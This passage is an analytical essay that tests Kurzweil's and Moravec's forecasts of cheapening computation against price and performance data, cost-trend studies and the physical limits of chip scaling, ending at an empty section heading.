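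### Reading the fitted curve

The fitted curve is

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the formula raises 3.4 to the power 0, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5. For 2000, the power is 1, so the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4. For 2026, the power is 1.26, and 3.4^1.26 is about 4.67, which gives an exponent of 17.0.

| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time on the curve |
|---|---|---|
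| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 10.5 months |

The curve fits Kurzweil's description of the trend well up to 1966. Its average doubling time is 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950, and 2.0 years between 1950 and 1966. The fit is worse for 1990, where the curve gives about 11 million cps, or 11 MIPS if one calculation counts as one instruction. Kurzweil wrote in the same essay that it had taken ninety years to reach the first MIPS per $1,000, and Moravec also gave $1,000 as the price of 1 MIPS in 1990. The curve is therefore about ten times too high for 1990, or nearly five years ahead of the machines.

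Kurzweil states that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the calculations of neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected nerve cells. He expected these calculations to dominate eventually and to cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones, particularly on partly analogue circuits. He estimated that a factor of 100 was equivalent to about six years of progress.

The formula's value for 2000 looks like a figure for conventional computing. If its 2,500 MIPS already included the hundredfold discount, $1,000 would have bought only 25 conventional MIPS that year, but according to Moravec, personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997. Because a smooth formula cannot include a hundredfold jump in 2000, the discount must enter somewhere along the later part of the curve. A comparison with conventional calculations in 2026 should therefore use about 10^15 cps per $1,000, since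 10^17 applies only to the discounted kind.

### How much the last few points matter

Trends fitted to these machines must give similar values for the past, but they diverge quickly beyond the data. The next table extrapolates from Kurzweil's value for 2000 in three ways.

| Assumption after 2000 | cps per $1,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth returns to its twentieth-century average (doubling every 2.1 years) | 10^13.1 |
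| Growth stays at the curve's rate for 2000 (doubling every 1.2 years) | 10^15.9 |
| The doubling time keeps shrinking, as on the curve | 10^17.0 |

The highest figure is about 8,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap depends on whether the fast growth around 2000 would last, and a further factor of 14 depends on whether growth would keep accelerating.

The evidence for acceleration since the war comes from a short stretch of the record. If computation per dollar had kept doubling every two years after 1980, then by 1997, the last year on Moravec's chart, it would have been about 1/36 of what his doubling times imply. The drop in doubling time from 18 months to one year in the 1990s accounts for only a factor of five of this difference, which is a small distance on a chart whose main divisions each represent a factor of a thousand.

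Benchmark error is unlikely to explain all of the steepening, since Moravec found that the test suites usually agreed to within a factor of two. The choice of machines could explain more. He noted that the machines of the 1990s lay closer together on his chart than earlier ones, probably because stiffer competition was driving out those that performed poorly for their price. When the worst machines disappear, the average rises faster than the best machine does. This steepens a line drawn through the middle of the points, but it cannot keep doing so indefinitely.

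Kurzweil's chart uses some of Moravec's data, so it is not an independent check on Moravec's chart. The source list for its 2005 version, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations per Second per $1,000, Logarithmic Plot*, includes Moravec's data file and his 1988 book, along with computing magazines, museum sites and online timelines. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT*, credits the figures for 1987 to 1994, part of his most important stretch of data, to Richard Wallace's computer architecture class at New York University, and names four students. The students may have done the job well, but two charts that share data can also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

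Nordhaus gathered data on 253 devices, every one for which he could find a minimum of information on price and performance, and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Moravec's factors for the periods before and after 1940 also indicate a break. This suggests a different reading of the century from Kurzweil's. Two straight lines, a shallow one for mechanical calculators and a steep one for electronic computers, look much like a gentle upward curve when someone fits a single formula through both, but they don't imply further acceleration. The change from mechanical to electronic computing happened once, and a forecaster would need some reason to expect another change as large.

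A temporary acceleration in clock speeds also contributed to the fast growth of the 1990s. In figures for personal computers sold in the United States, clock speeds rose only about fourfold in the first decade and somewhat less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995, but began climbing much faster around 1994. Kurzweil and Moravec drew their charts during this faster climb, which ended in the mid-2000s.

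### Comparing adding machines with computers

Placing a machine on the chart requires a date, and a product can have several. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi gives the example of 16-kilobit memory chips, which were available in 1976. They may belong in 1983 if the date is to reflect the year of lowest production cost, as in Moore's original definition. For something that doubles every year, a seven-year difference amounts to a factor of 128. Tuomi points out that anyone free to move points sideways can easily make them fall on a straight line.

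The machines also did different work. Before the Second World War, nearly all commercial calculating machines could only add. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 census could not even add in general, because it only counted how many people fell into each category. In a government test in 1889, it handled 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds. *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of Nordhaus's study, compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer, which could not have beaten a ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. The "Robinson" machine is even harder to place on the trend line, because it compared long streams of coded text for wartime codebreakers and never had a market price.

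Nordhaus linked several measures together. His unit was the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. For early machines, he used the time they took to add. For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, he used a formula that also includes features such as memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles. For later computers, he used standard test programs.

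By this method, performance improved over manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard, a range of five and a half doublings. Nordhaus acknowledges that an ideal index would track the changing mix of tasks and the value of each, but that nobody has the data to build one. He also leaves out the contribution of software, networks and displays.

Kurzweil's curve rises by a factor of 250 trillion between 1900 and 2000, which is more than the top of Nordhaus's range, though the two do not measure quite the same thing. Part of the reason is the curve's low starting point. A value of 10^−5 cps per $1,000 means that $1,000 worth of machine performed one calculation every 28 hours. At that rate, a machine that did one addition a second would have cost $100 million. But by 1909 the Burroughs company could show an office clerk adding columns of figures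 six times as fast with its machine as by hand. Either a "calculation" at the left of the chart is a much larger operation than an addition, or the curve begins far too low.

Even if the 1900 value were ten thousand times too low, computation per dollar would still have grown 25-billion-fold over the century, doubling about every three years. Errors of this size matter more for the shape of the curve. Raising the 1900 value flattens the curve through the early decades, which makes the bend at mid-century look more like the break that Nordhaus found.

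### Tuomi's evidence from prices

Tuomi mainly disputed the common belief that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. He tested the claim against data on transistor counts, processor speeds and prices, and argued that no version of it matched.

The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade. After the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, the doubling time was closer to 33 months, and within the Pentium families of the 1990s it was about 54 months. Growth sped up again around 2000, mostly because Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. These figures are evidence against a smooth law for transistors, but they have little bearing on Kurzweil's chart, which does not use transistor counts.

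Processor speed seems to count more heavily against the extrapolation, but it leaves out price. Measured in MIPS, Intel's processors became about ten times faster in their first ten years, doubling every three years and a little more, and the next decade was similar. In Moravec's account, 1 MIPS cost $100,000 in a minicomputer of the early 1980s, $10,000 in a workstation by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in a personal computer in 1990. A researcher's machine got no faster, but computation per dollar grew a hundredfold, which over ten years is a doubling every 18 months.

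For prices, Tuomi relied on studies by economists. A computer sold in 1999 does far more than one sold in 1989, so economists adjust for quality. One way is to estimate what buyers pay for each feature by comparing the machines on sale. If a faster processor adds $500 to the price of an otherwise identical computer, and a year later the faster computer costs what the slower one used to, the improvement was worth $500. Economists call a price index adjusted this way a hedonic price index.

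By 1990, studies of this kind had mostly found that computer prices fell by 20 to 30 percent a year. Tuomi converts this into a halving every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20 or 30 percent a year. Prices that fall 20 percent a year halve in about 37 months, and prices that fall 30 percent a year halve in about 23. These corrected times are closer to 18 months but still longer. The next table gives the yearly declines from the studies Tuomi cites and the halving times they imply.

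| Quality-adjusted price | Period | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe computers | 1951–1984 | 22% | 33 months |
| Desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| Desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| Desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |
| Personal computers, another method | 1995–2000 | 17% | 45 months |
| Microprocessors | 1985–1996 | 35% | 19 months |
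| Memory chips | 1974–1979 | 41% | 16 months |
| Memory chips | 1986–1996 | 19% | 39 months |

Tuomi is right that an 18-month halving was not an established fact about computer prices. For almost the same years in the late 1990s, two methods give halving times of 16 and 45 months. But Moravec and Kurzweil needed to know how many calculations a dollar buys, and a hedonic index measures what improvements are worth to buyers. A buyer may care little about a processor twice as fast if other parts limit the computer's speed. Nordhaus measured performance directly and found markedly larger price declines than the official statistics, so Tuomi's indexes probably understate the growth that matters for the forecast.

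Tuomi also argued that computing power has no clear definition, so nobody can show that it has grown exponentially. He pointed out that the processor in the first IBM personal computers took an average of 12 clock ticks per instruction, while processors around 2000 completed three or more instructions per tick. He added that manufacturers learned to tune their software to the test programs, and that new programs absorbed much of the extra speed. The ambiguity is real, but even a factor of a hundred is small beside growth of many billionfold. It matters much more when estimating the doubling time in a single decade, and so it weakens the claim that the doubling time was shrinking.

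Price studies disagree about whether the trend is accelerating, as Kurzweil claims. The time it took desktop computer prices to halve fell from 42 months to 16, which supports him, although Tuomi suggests that easier credit for buyers may explain some of the change. Over roughly the same period, the decline in memory prices slowed from halving every 16 months to halving every 39.

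## Testing whether the trend is a general law of technology

Critics often object that Moore's law concerns only semiconductors, so it cannot support a prediction about intelligence, or even about computing once chips stop improving. How much this weakens the forecast depends on which argument the critic has in mind.

No one can derive a date for human-level AI from a component count. The criticism therefore refutes the popular version of the forecast, in which Moore's law itself leads to human-level AI.

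Moravec bases his argument on a record of falling computing costs that begins six decades before the first chip, so the criticism does not invalidate the record. But nearly all of the gain since the 1970s came from machines built with chips, so Moravec needs a reason to expect another technology to take over if chips stop improving.

Kurzweil called Moore's law, his fifth paradigm of computing, a narrow statement about transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 while computing went on improving. He based his case on a wider claim, which he called the law of accelerating returns, that every evolutionary process speeds up and that technology is one such process. A critic has to show that this wider law is false or unsupported, because Kurzweil had already said that Moore's law is only about chips.

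### The law of accelerating returns

The fullest short statement of the law is by Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. He gives four causes:

1. An evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next. DNA, for example, gave living things a way to record their designs, so later changes could build on earlier ones.
2. People spend more on a process as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up its growth, as in his model of computing.
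3. As a paradigm nears the top of its S-curve, research money moves to a successor.
4. The process does not run out of resources in the way that rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. It feeds on its own accumulated "order" and on the variety of its surroundings, and Kurzweil considers both practically unlimited.

His best example of the third cause is the vacuum tube. Engineers kept shrinking tubes during the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors were selling well in portable radios, so a working replacement was available.

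Kurzweil's law is hard to test as he words it. He defines order as how well information fits a purpose, such as survival for an animal or profit for a program that trades stocks. Order differs from complexity, since a simpler solution may fit better. He concludes that order increases exponentially but gives no unit for it, and without a unit nobody can tell exponential growth from any other kind. His "paradigm shift rate" has the same problem. He estimated that it doubles every ten years and inferred that the 21st century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, but he did not explain how to measure a year of progress.

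Measuring product costs is one way to test the law. If it holds for technology in general, costs should fall exponentially across many industries, and they should fall faster over time.

### What the cost records show

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) quote and dispute Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that computers have spoiled people into expecting it. They collected inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware, using every record they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data. The records span 10 to 39 years.

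They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before some past year, forecasting the later costs, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This test is stricter than checking how well a curve fits, since a flexible formula can fit the past and still forecast badly. One of Nordhaus's formulas did that, and they dropped it. A formula in which costs fall exponentially over time did nearly as well as the best of the others. On this evidence, computers improve at a different rate from beer or gas pipelines but follow much the same curve.

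A second study, Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), shows the size of that difference more clearly. They began with 66 technologies and found statistically significant improvement in 53. The table gives some of their estimates, converted into the time it takes for cost to halve.

| Technology | Years of data | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
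| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 36% | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 8% | 9 years |
| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | 7% | 10 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

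The top five rows are the five fastest of the 53 technologies. The sixth, polyester fibre, improved a third as fast as the fifth, laser diodes. A millionfold fall in cost takes 28 years at the transistor's rate and 138 years at the solar panel's. So even if every technology improved exponentially, that would not be enough to date human-level AI, because the date depends on the rate, which has to come from the record of computing itself.

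The trend does not hold for every technology. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and the price of electricity from new American nuclear plants rose two- or threefold. In related work on more than a hundred minerals, Farmer and his collaborators found none whose price changed by as much as a factor of ten in a century.

The sample probably makes progress look more regular than it is. Both teams used whatever records existed, and products that never sell seldom leave a long price history. About three quarters of the 53 improving technologies are chemicals, and Farmer and Lafond took much of the chemical data from a consultancy's 1972 book, so those figures come from the post-war boom.

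### How far wrong a steady trend can go

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how much error to expect. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and next year's change starts from wherever the shock left it. In the simplest case, if the forecaster estimates the average from m past yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, then

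expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows with the square of τ because a small error in slope adds up every year.

In about 6,400 hindcasts of up to 20 years, errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond added a correction because good and bad years each tended to come in runs. With this correction, the forecast for transistors is a 22,000-fold fall in cost over 20 years, with a typical error of a factor of six either way, equivalent to about three and a half years of progress at the transistor's rate.

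That is encouraging for Moravec and Kurzweil. Ordinary irregularity in a fast trend should shift a crossing date by a few years, or perhaps seven in an unlucky case. But the estimate assumes that the future will resemble the past of these 53 technologies, including its sudden breaks. It does not account for a physical limit that chips may have and that most of the other technologies had not reached.

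The same tests give less support to the claim that progress accelerates. If costs fell ever faster, forecasts based on past averages would be too pessimistic, and including older data would make them worse. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved with more years of past data, up to 16 years, the longest history they could test well. Beyond about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Nagy and colleagues likewise report a strong tendency towards constant exponential rates.

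A slow acceleration could still go undetected in these records. On Kurzweil's curve for computing, the growth rate rises by only 28 percent in 20 years, which would be hard to detect in a short, noisy series. Nagy and colleagues also cite evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Acceleration therefore remains possible for computing, but the other technologies provide no evidence for it.

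### Wright's law and the role of production

The best forecasts in the 2013 study came from a formula older than Moore's. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building aeroplanes fell as factories gained experience. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers extended the idea to whole industries, and Wright's law now means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles:

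cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent.

This formula does not include time, but its predictions are very hard to distinguish from a steady fall in cost over time. If cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20 percent every two years, exactly as it would if it depended on time. In general, if production grows as e^(gt), cost falls as e^(−wgt). Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed it. Production grew roughly exponentially in nearly all of their 62 cases, and the value of w they measured matched the one Sahal's algebra gives. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) similarly reports that Wright's law forecast only slightly better than a formula based on time, and that when one formula missed badly, the other usually missed in the same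 direction and by a similar amount.

Wright's law and the time trend would give different forecasts if production growth changed. If production began to double every four years, Wright's law would give a 20 percent fall in cost every four years, while the time trend would continue as before. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between the two forecasts. Falling costs could also be the cause of rising production rather than its result, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

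The difference matters for extrapolations based only on dates. If experience drives the fall in cost, computation gets cheaper at a steady rate only while production grows exponentially. Moore calculated in 1995 that chip sales could not outgrow the world economy for long. Kurzweil's second cause, the growing resources that success attracts, depends on the same growth.

### DNA sequencing, airliners and drugs

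Kurzweil used DNA sequencing as one of his examples in 2001, and later data have supported him. NHGRI, the US government's institute for genome research, tracked costs at the laboratories it funded, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives the full figures. The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $562 in May 2022, a factor of about 170,000.

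| Period | Cost at start and end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,666 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 to $562 | 33 months |

The steep fall in sequencing costs in the middle of the period came when laboratories switched to machines that read many short fragments at once. This fits Kurzweil's idea that a new paradigm can renew progress, but not steady acceleration, because costs fell more slowly in the decade after the switch than in the years before it. Extrapolating from the four fast years would have put the cost of a genome in 2022 at a twentieth of a cent.

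The series also shows that a cost trend can depend on definitions. NHGRI calculated the cost of a genome from the cost of reading a million letters of DNA. It first assumed that laboratories read each stretch six times, then raised this to thirty from April 2008 because the fragments were shorter. It left out most of the cost of analysing the sequence afterwards. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that one curve can still describe the field, since machines that read longer stretches cost more but give more useful data. The official series stops in 2022. In October, Ultima Genomics (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced a $60 genome, which suggests that costs are still falling quickly. The company did not list the costs it had counted, so the figure does not belong on the same curve.

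Airliner speed is the standard example of a trend that stopped. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. If speed had kept growing at that rate, airliners would now fly at around 20,000 kilometres an hour, but they still fly at about 900. Concorde flew at more than twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has replaced it. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and few passengers would pay for the extra fuel. Aircraft kept improving in other ways, such as fuel use and safety, which supports a belief in general progress but not a forecast that depends on one particular quantity continuing to grow.

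The trend went backwards in drug discovery. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, who found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's name spelled backwards. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that there has been a modest recovery since 2010, partly because companies turned to rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

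During the same decades, several of the industry's tools, including DNA sequencing, became many times cheaper. Scannell gives two main reasons why this did not help more. First, when a drug's patent expires, cheap copies of it compete with every later drug for that disease, so companies move on to diseases that have resisted treatment. Second, the laboratory and animal tests for those diseases, such as advanced Alzheimer's, are poor predictors of what will work in people, so testing a hundred times as many compounds achieves little.

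Drug research is a direct counterexample to Kurzweil's first cause. Earlier progress gave each generation of researchers better tools than the last, but this feedback was too weak to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. Cheaper inputs speed up a process only if those inputs were limiting it, and the falling price of computation doesn't show that computation is what limits AI.

### The chart of evolutionary milestones

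Kurzweil cites a history of milestones as evidence that acceleration extends beyond technology. By his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago) took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged in hundreds of thousands. Early tools such as the wheel took tens of thousands of years to develop and spread, the printing press took about a century, and the mobile phone only a few years.

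In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted major events in biological evolution and human technology on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

Critics, including Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled lists of milestones himself, charge that such lists over-represent recent events. People know far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, so they divide it into more milestones. The World Wide Web gets its own entry, as the wheel does, while thousands of years of improvements to stone tools may share one.

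The chart's design makes this worse. The gap between a past event and the next one on the list cannot be longer than the time from the first event to the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. If someone picks events from a billion years ago, 100 million, 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago, the gaps are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million, and so on, and they form a straight line whatever the events were. A scholar in 1500 could have drawn the same line, ending with gunpowder, the printing press and the voyages to America, and concluded that change was about to become infinitely fast.

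Kurzweil says in his defence that he used fifteen lists from different sources and that they agree. This answers the suspicion that he chose the events to suit himself. But the compilers all looked back from about the same date, so they could share a bias without copying one another.

The claim also fits the geological dates for early life badly. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the oldest widely accepted fossils of cells are about 3.5 billion years old. Cells with a nucleus took well over another billion years to appear. The step from simple to complex cells therefore seems to have taken longer than the origin of life, although Kurzweil's account implies it should have been quicker.

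Modis also argued that the milestones fit an S-curve, in which case the pace of change would soon start to slow. Because the milestones are consistent with both an approaching singularity and a slowdown, they are weak evidence for either.

The time an invention takes to spread is better evidence, because researchers can count users. Inventions probably do spread faster than they used to. But the web spread quickly partly because telephone lines and personal computers were already in place, and a product can spread quickly without improving quickly in what it can do.

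### Limiting the law to information technology

Kurzweil's claims about where the law could be measured were narrower than his claims about where it applied. In 2001 he wrote that the law applied to "all of technology" but that one could measure it with remarkable precision in information-based technologies. In 2004 he gave a figure only for those technologies, saying that their power and price-performance were roughly doubling every year.

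Airliners and milk are not counterexamples to the narrower claim that information technologies improve exponentially. But this claim becomes circular if people call a technology an information technology because it improves exponentially, since no evidence could then count against it. For example, a defender could exclude drug discovery until genome data had made it efficient, and only then call it an information technology.

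Defining information technology in advance avoids the problem. The definition could, for example, cover any technology whose main function is to store, process, transmit or read data. The five fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table all meet this definition: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, DNA sequencing and, because of their use in communications, laser diodes. The result does not depend on chips alone, since hard disks improved through advances in magnetism and mechanics. The narrower claim is therefore true, but it could have turned out false.

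Even among information technologies, the trend has exceptions. Televisions receive and display information, yet the cost of black-and-white sets, ignoring improvements in quality, took ten years to halve. The cost of DNA sequencing has halved every 33 months since 2012, much slower than a doubling of price-performance every year. Five technologies are also a small sample, especially when they depend on one another. Cheap processors create demand for memory and disks, and sequencing machines need computers to interpret their output.

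Kurzweil introduced the law of accelerating returns to explain why computing should keep improving after chips reach their limit. When he restricts the law to information technologies, it still covers AI hardware, but most of its evidence is then the past record of computing and of products that improved alongside it. The four earlier paradigm changes make a fifth plausible, but a forecaster still has to find out whether a successor to today's chips exists and how good it is.

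## Judging whether computation will keep getting cheaper

A trend can fit decades of data and still stop, and forecasters can seldom tell from past data when it will. On the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, a quantity x with a ceiling L grows at the rate k(1 − x/L), where k is its starting rate. At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1 percent, too little to detect in noisy price records. Yet if the quantity doubled every two years at first, it reaches half its ceiling 13 years later and is then growing at half its original rate.

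A forecaster therefore needs other evidence. One approach, which Moore used in 1975, is to split past growth into its sources and consider how much further each could go. It also helps to know whether each improvement costs more than the last, whether a replacement technology is ready, and how prices have changed recently.

### Warnings that failed

Moravec answered the sceptics of 1998 by recounting earlier warnings. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles saying that chip details would soon stop shrinking. They argued that each component was defined by so few impurity atoms that random variation would soon ruin most components. They also warned that wires were getting close enough to disturb each other's signals, that heat was building up, and that radiation was erasing stored bits.

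Engineers solved all of these problems. They switched to shorter-wavelength light, found a more precise way to implant impurities, lowered voltages and removed radioactive material from the packaging. Moravec's explanation is that the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, while the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting existing processes. Companies paid to develop the alternatives once they needed them.

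A second wave of warnings came in 1996, when the cost of a new chip factory was approaching a billion dollars and chip features were nearing 0.1 micrometres, a size at which electrons would tunnel out of transistors. Moravec replied that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller numbers at a somewhat higher cost per chip, and that the billion-dollar plants were therefore a sign of fierce competition. Manufacturers went well past 0.1 micrometres within a decade.

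The 1996 warnings were partly right. Leakage and heat ended the rise in clock speeds in the mid-2000s, about when the pessimists had expected trouble. By then, lowering the voltage, one of the remedies of the 1970s, had stopped working. Moravec's history is a good reason to doubt an engineer who says that a particular obstacle has no solution, but a weaker reason to expect a replacement for every remedy that stops working.

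### Moore on the end of the trend

Moore told an audience of chip engineers in 2003, as eWEEK reported, "No exponential is forever. Your job is to delay forever." In the news report *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, he recalled that people had once expected progress to stop at features of 0.25 micrometres, and he saw no insurmountable barrier among the problems then in view. By 2007 he expected the law to last "another decade, a decade and a half", according to Engadget's *Gordon Moore predicts end to Moore's law in 10 years*. In 2015 he told Courtland that he saw it dying "in the next decade or so".

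So over twelve years, Moore repeatedly put the end about ten years away. He told Courtland that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead, that there always seemed to be some kind of wall after that, and that the walls kept receding. His predictions are therefore better evidence of how far ahead engineers can plan than of where the limit lies.

He thought two limits were fundamental, the speed of light and the size of atoms, and credited both to the physicist Stephen Hawking. Light travels about 9 centimetres during one tick of a 3,500-megahertz clock, and signals in a chip's wiring are much slower. These delays limit how quickly one step can follow another across a large machine, but not how many steps the machine can do at once.

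The size of atoms sets a harder limit on shrinking transistors. The thinnest parts of the newest transistors measure around 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), or roughly 20 silicon atoms. Doubling the density by shrinking transistors reduces every length to 0.7 of its old value, so four more doublings would leave about five atoms. Long before that, electrons would tunnel through the barriers meant to hold them. Shrinking could supply a few more doublings at best, whereas Moravec needed twenty from the workstation of his day.

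Factory costs may be a third limit, but pessimists overestimated their growth by extrapolating too freely. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay from the late 1990s, observed that the price of a chip factory seemed to double with each three-year generation. Starting from a billion dollars in 1996, that rule gives a trillion by 2026, but leading factories actually cost tens of billions. Moore said in 2015 that the $3 million Intel started with would no longer pay to install a single tool, but that each tool produced far more transistors than before. He expected physical limits to end the trend before financial ones, and thought manufacturers would keep cutting costs for quite a while after they could no longer make components smaller.

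### The growing effort behind each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research each doubling takes. They treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the "effective" number of researchers working on chips by dividing the combined research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, which means research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

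The size of the fall in productivity depends on which research is counted. Counting only the share of each firm's spending that matches its semiconductor patents gives an 8-fold fall, while a broad count gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but that figure means little because Intel was tiny in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, so if growth slowed towards the end, productivity fell even further.

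These results count against Kurzweil's model of acceleration, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending. Kurzweil meant spending on computers, but if we substitute spending on research, his equation becomes the one that Bloom and colleagues tested and rejected. If that equation were correct, an 18-fold increase in research effort would have shortened the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

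The reason productivity fell is less clear. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, treats Moore's law as a case where physical limits and rising costs act together and are hard to separate. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry expanded its research so fast that it quickly used up the easier ideas. Neither explanation implies that progress will suddenly stop. If productivity keeps falling at its historical rate, the industry has to double its research effort every decade to maintain the pace of progress, which it can afford as long as sales keep growing.

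### Do better computers speed up the design of computers?

Kurzweil held that better computers help engineers design the next ones. They do, since nobody could lay out a chip with 200 billion transistors by hand. But the researchers whom Bloom and colleagues counted for 2014 had vastly better computers than researchers had in 1971, and each contributed far less to the growth rate. Over those four decades, this feedback was too weak to offset the increasing difficulty of the work, though growth would presumably have slowed without it.

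AI could strengthen the feedback, because it can do some of the research as well as the drafting. Google has used a machine-learning program called AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its AI processors, although other specialists dispute that it does better than conventional tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming processor, and had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent by speeding up one piece of code. These gains are useful but small compared with a doubling.

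Under the equation used by Bloom and colleagues, growth could speed up even while productivity per researcher kept falling, if AI systems multiplied the effective number of researchers by ten in a few years. Manufacturing would then be the more likely bottleneck. A new factory takes years to build, and a wafer spends months in the factory, so engineers testing a new process have to wait months for the result, however quickly they or their software came up with the process.

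### What was supposed to come next

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 because he thought transistor features would be only a few atoms wide by then. A succession of paradigms keeps the overall trend going only if each new technology is nearly as cheap per calculation as the old one when the old one levels off. If the new technology arrives ten years late, a trend that doubled every two years loses five doublings, a factor of 32.

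Kurzweil thought it was obvious that engineers would move from flat chips to three-dimensional circuits like the brain's, perhaps built from nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. He estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. He also listed three-dimensional silicon, optical, DNA and quantum computing as possible successors.

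Moravec expected ordinary chips to adopt quantum dots and single-electron transistors, which switch by the interference of electron waves. In 1998 most of these devices worked only within a few degrees of absolute zero, because a little heat scrambled the interference pattern. Smaller devices have wider patterns that heat disturbs less, so at about 10 nanometres they would work at room temperature. Moravec thought they might offer a thousand times the density of existing circuits and possibly a thousand times the speed. He expected this adoption to begin within about ten years.

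Neither successor arrived, and manufacturers instead reached dimensions of around 10 nanometres with conventional transistors in redesigned shapes. In 2019, the year of Kurzweil's deadline, a team at MIT built a working processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, fewer than Intel had put on a chip in 1978. Moore had warned in 2015 that a silicon chip with several billion transistors would be hard to beat. A new device has to compete with fifty years of manufacturing skill, and a laboratory demonstration gives little idea of how long it will take to catch up.

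Kurzweil was partly right that chips would be built in three dimensions. Flash memory chips now have hundreds of layers of cells, and makers of AI processors stack memory chips. But logic circuits have stayed almost flat, partly because heat does not easily escape from the inner layers of a stack.

### What came instead

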